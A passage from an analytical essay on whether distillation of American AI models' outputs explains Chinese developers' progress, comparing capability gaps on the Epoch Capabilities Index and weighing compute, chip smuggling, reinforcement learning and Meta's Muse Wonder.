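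The share may also be shrinking. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation mattered more when fine-tuning on examples provided most of the improvement over a base model. Now that developers do much more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning contributes less.

Lambert thought the Claude data reported in February could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he didn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' success at those stages. He also doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect on the time lag.

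Distillation clearly gives followers a way to buy the use of scarce chips. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute, since the provider's chips do the work and the customer pays only for what it uses. At Fable 5's list price for output, the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax would cost $5 million. According to AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay for an American model to solve a hard problem once, then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

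Epoch AI names other limits on distillation. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, though this matters less for a company like Moonshot, whose models are among the largest in the world. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse on other tasks, so public scores could exaggerate how much compute distillation saves. Leading developers can also withhold their best models so that others can't distill them.

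### The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

If distillation had a large effect, that effect might be visible in the gap between the best American and Chinese models. SCSP estimated the gap at 26 points in 2023, then at 3 and later 9 points in 2025, from a chart of scores that Epoch AI has since revised. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, and gives the gap on the day of a major release.

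| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Baichuan2-13B (102.6) | 23.6 |
| September 24, 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Qwen-14B (112.6) | 13.6 |
| May 7, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | 3.0 |
| December 26, 2024 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.6 |
| January 20, 2025 | o1 (142.7) | R1 (139.7) | 3.0 |
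| July 25, 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | Qwen3 Thinking (144.8) | 2.7 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7.0 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 |
| July 16, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 |

The gap depends heavily on when it is measured. It shrank by ten points during September 2023, when Chinese developers released two stronger models, and by more than six points on the day R1 came out. It usually widens when an American company releases a model and narrows when a Chinese one does. The revised data also make K3 look less exceptional, since Alibaba's Qwen3 had come closer to the lead a year earlier.

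The scores are also uncertain enough that a change of two or three points means little. Epoch AI's 90% range for Baichuan2-13B is 18 points wide, and the ranges for K3 and Fable 5 overlap slightly.

The gap looks steadier when measured in time. In data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of four months and eight points in early 2026. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier normally takes almost seven months to gain eight points. Lags measured between individual releases depend heavily on which releases are compared.

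By November 2026, the leaders' advantage seemed to be growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. That is near the top of the range projected from Epoch AI's trend. At its earlier pace of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would have reached about 162 by then, 12 points behind.

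Cybersecurity shows a similar lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. At the usual rate of progress, nine months would be about 10.5 points, roughly the size of the gap in April.

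### Why a steady gap doesn't reveal its cause

Even a perfectly steady gap would not show that distillation keeps followers close. Suppose that a model's score rises by $k$ points each time its developer's effective compute grows tenfold. If copying makes the follower's compute go $m$ times as far and doesn't help the leader, the gap in points is

$$G = k \log_{10}\left(\frac{R}{m}\right)$$

If the compute ratio $R$ and the gain $m$ are constant, the capability gap stays the same however fast both sides improve. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much distillation helps. A tenfold compute gap and a nine-point capability gap could mean that $k$ is 9 and distillation does nothing, or that $k$ is 22.6 and distillation makes the follower's compute go four times as far.

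Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little because the overall compute gap has probably changed little. This explanation gives distillation no special role. If it is right, the capability gap should widen as American companies complete enormous data centers that Chinese companies can't match. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said it may already be widening.

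A sudden change would be more informative than a steady gap. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural speedup in Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, but scaling01 considered this a poor way to date distillation. Tuning models for well-known tests, the greater ease of catching up, or luck could have produced the same change. Looking only at the two fastest-growing Chinese developers would also exaggerate the speedup.

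Epoch AI also mentions an analysis of the words and phrases that different models overuse. The patterns could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give them. Such patterns may help show whose text a model learned from, but they don't show how much that text improved the model.

### Chips, engineering and shared methods

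In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum (2026) estimates that the United States controls about three quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China 15%. He argues that talent and engineering alone can't overcome that disadvantage. Since distillation addresses China's main bottleneck, he thinks it very likely explains a significant part of the country's progress, though he grants that the size of the effect would be hard to measure.

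The argument is plausible, but one of his examples is weak. He cites a model, apparently Alpaca, that Stanford researchers built from Llama in 2023 for $600. That price leaves out the cost of the base model, and Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models of that generation had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

China's shortage of chips may also be smaller than it looks. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and some smuggle them in. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8 that trade data suggest smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. The more compute Chinese developers have, the less distillation is needed to explain their results.

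Engineering is another possible explanation. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, on the same base as K3. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company attributes the improvement to using much more reinforcement learning compute, across hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. This is Moonshot's own account, and it doesn't rule out that copied text also helped, but it fits Lambert's view that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

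Methods and training data also flow from China to the United States. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. The company pretrained Inkling itself but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning, which was legal because Moonshot's models are open. Inkling scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as K2.5's 148.2. To the extent that American developers learn from Chinese models, distillation narrows the gap less than a calculation that counts only China's gains would suggest.

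The US official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress therefore claimed more than the public evidence supports. The two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several made a more defensible claim, though they also had reason to play it down. Whether distillation could be the main reason depends on the size of the gain. Because gains in compute multiply, a factor of about 3.2 covers half of a tenfold gap, and two such gains cover all of it. By this measure, a fourfold gain from distillation would cover 60% of the gap, and one could fairly call that the main reason. A gain of 1.6, as in the table's 50% case, would cover only 20%.

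The answer probably also differs between companies. Interconnected predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large companies have other sources of data, such as ByteDance's videos and records of how people use Xiaomi's devices.

### Meta's Muse Wonder

Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1, yet R1 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta, one of the biggest spenders on AI, is a more recent example. It hired heavily to build a new research group and introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026.

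Less than two weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model a score of 55. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. K3.1 Pro was therefore 11 points ahead of Muse Wonder and 10 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis scored at 65.

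That may make Meta look weaker than it is. The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, not the Full version. The index also favors particular kinds of work. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on it, although Astra had one of the highest scores on Epoch AI's broader index. Meta's earlier Muse Spark 1.2 was only about two points behind Kimi K3 on Epoch's index in August.

Compute alone doesn't easily explain why Meta scores below Moonshot, since Meta has far more of it. Nor does a lack of teacher models. American providers' terms forbid Meta from using their outputs to build a competitor, but it can legally train on open Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did. According to Constantin, Moonshot has even begun to distill Meta's models.

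Outsiders don't know how much text from other companies' models Meta used to train Muse Wonder. If Meta used very little while Moonshot copied a great deal from Claude, the comparison would suggest that distillation matters a lot. If both used about the same amount, Moonshot's lead would have to come from something else, such as better reinforcement learning.
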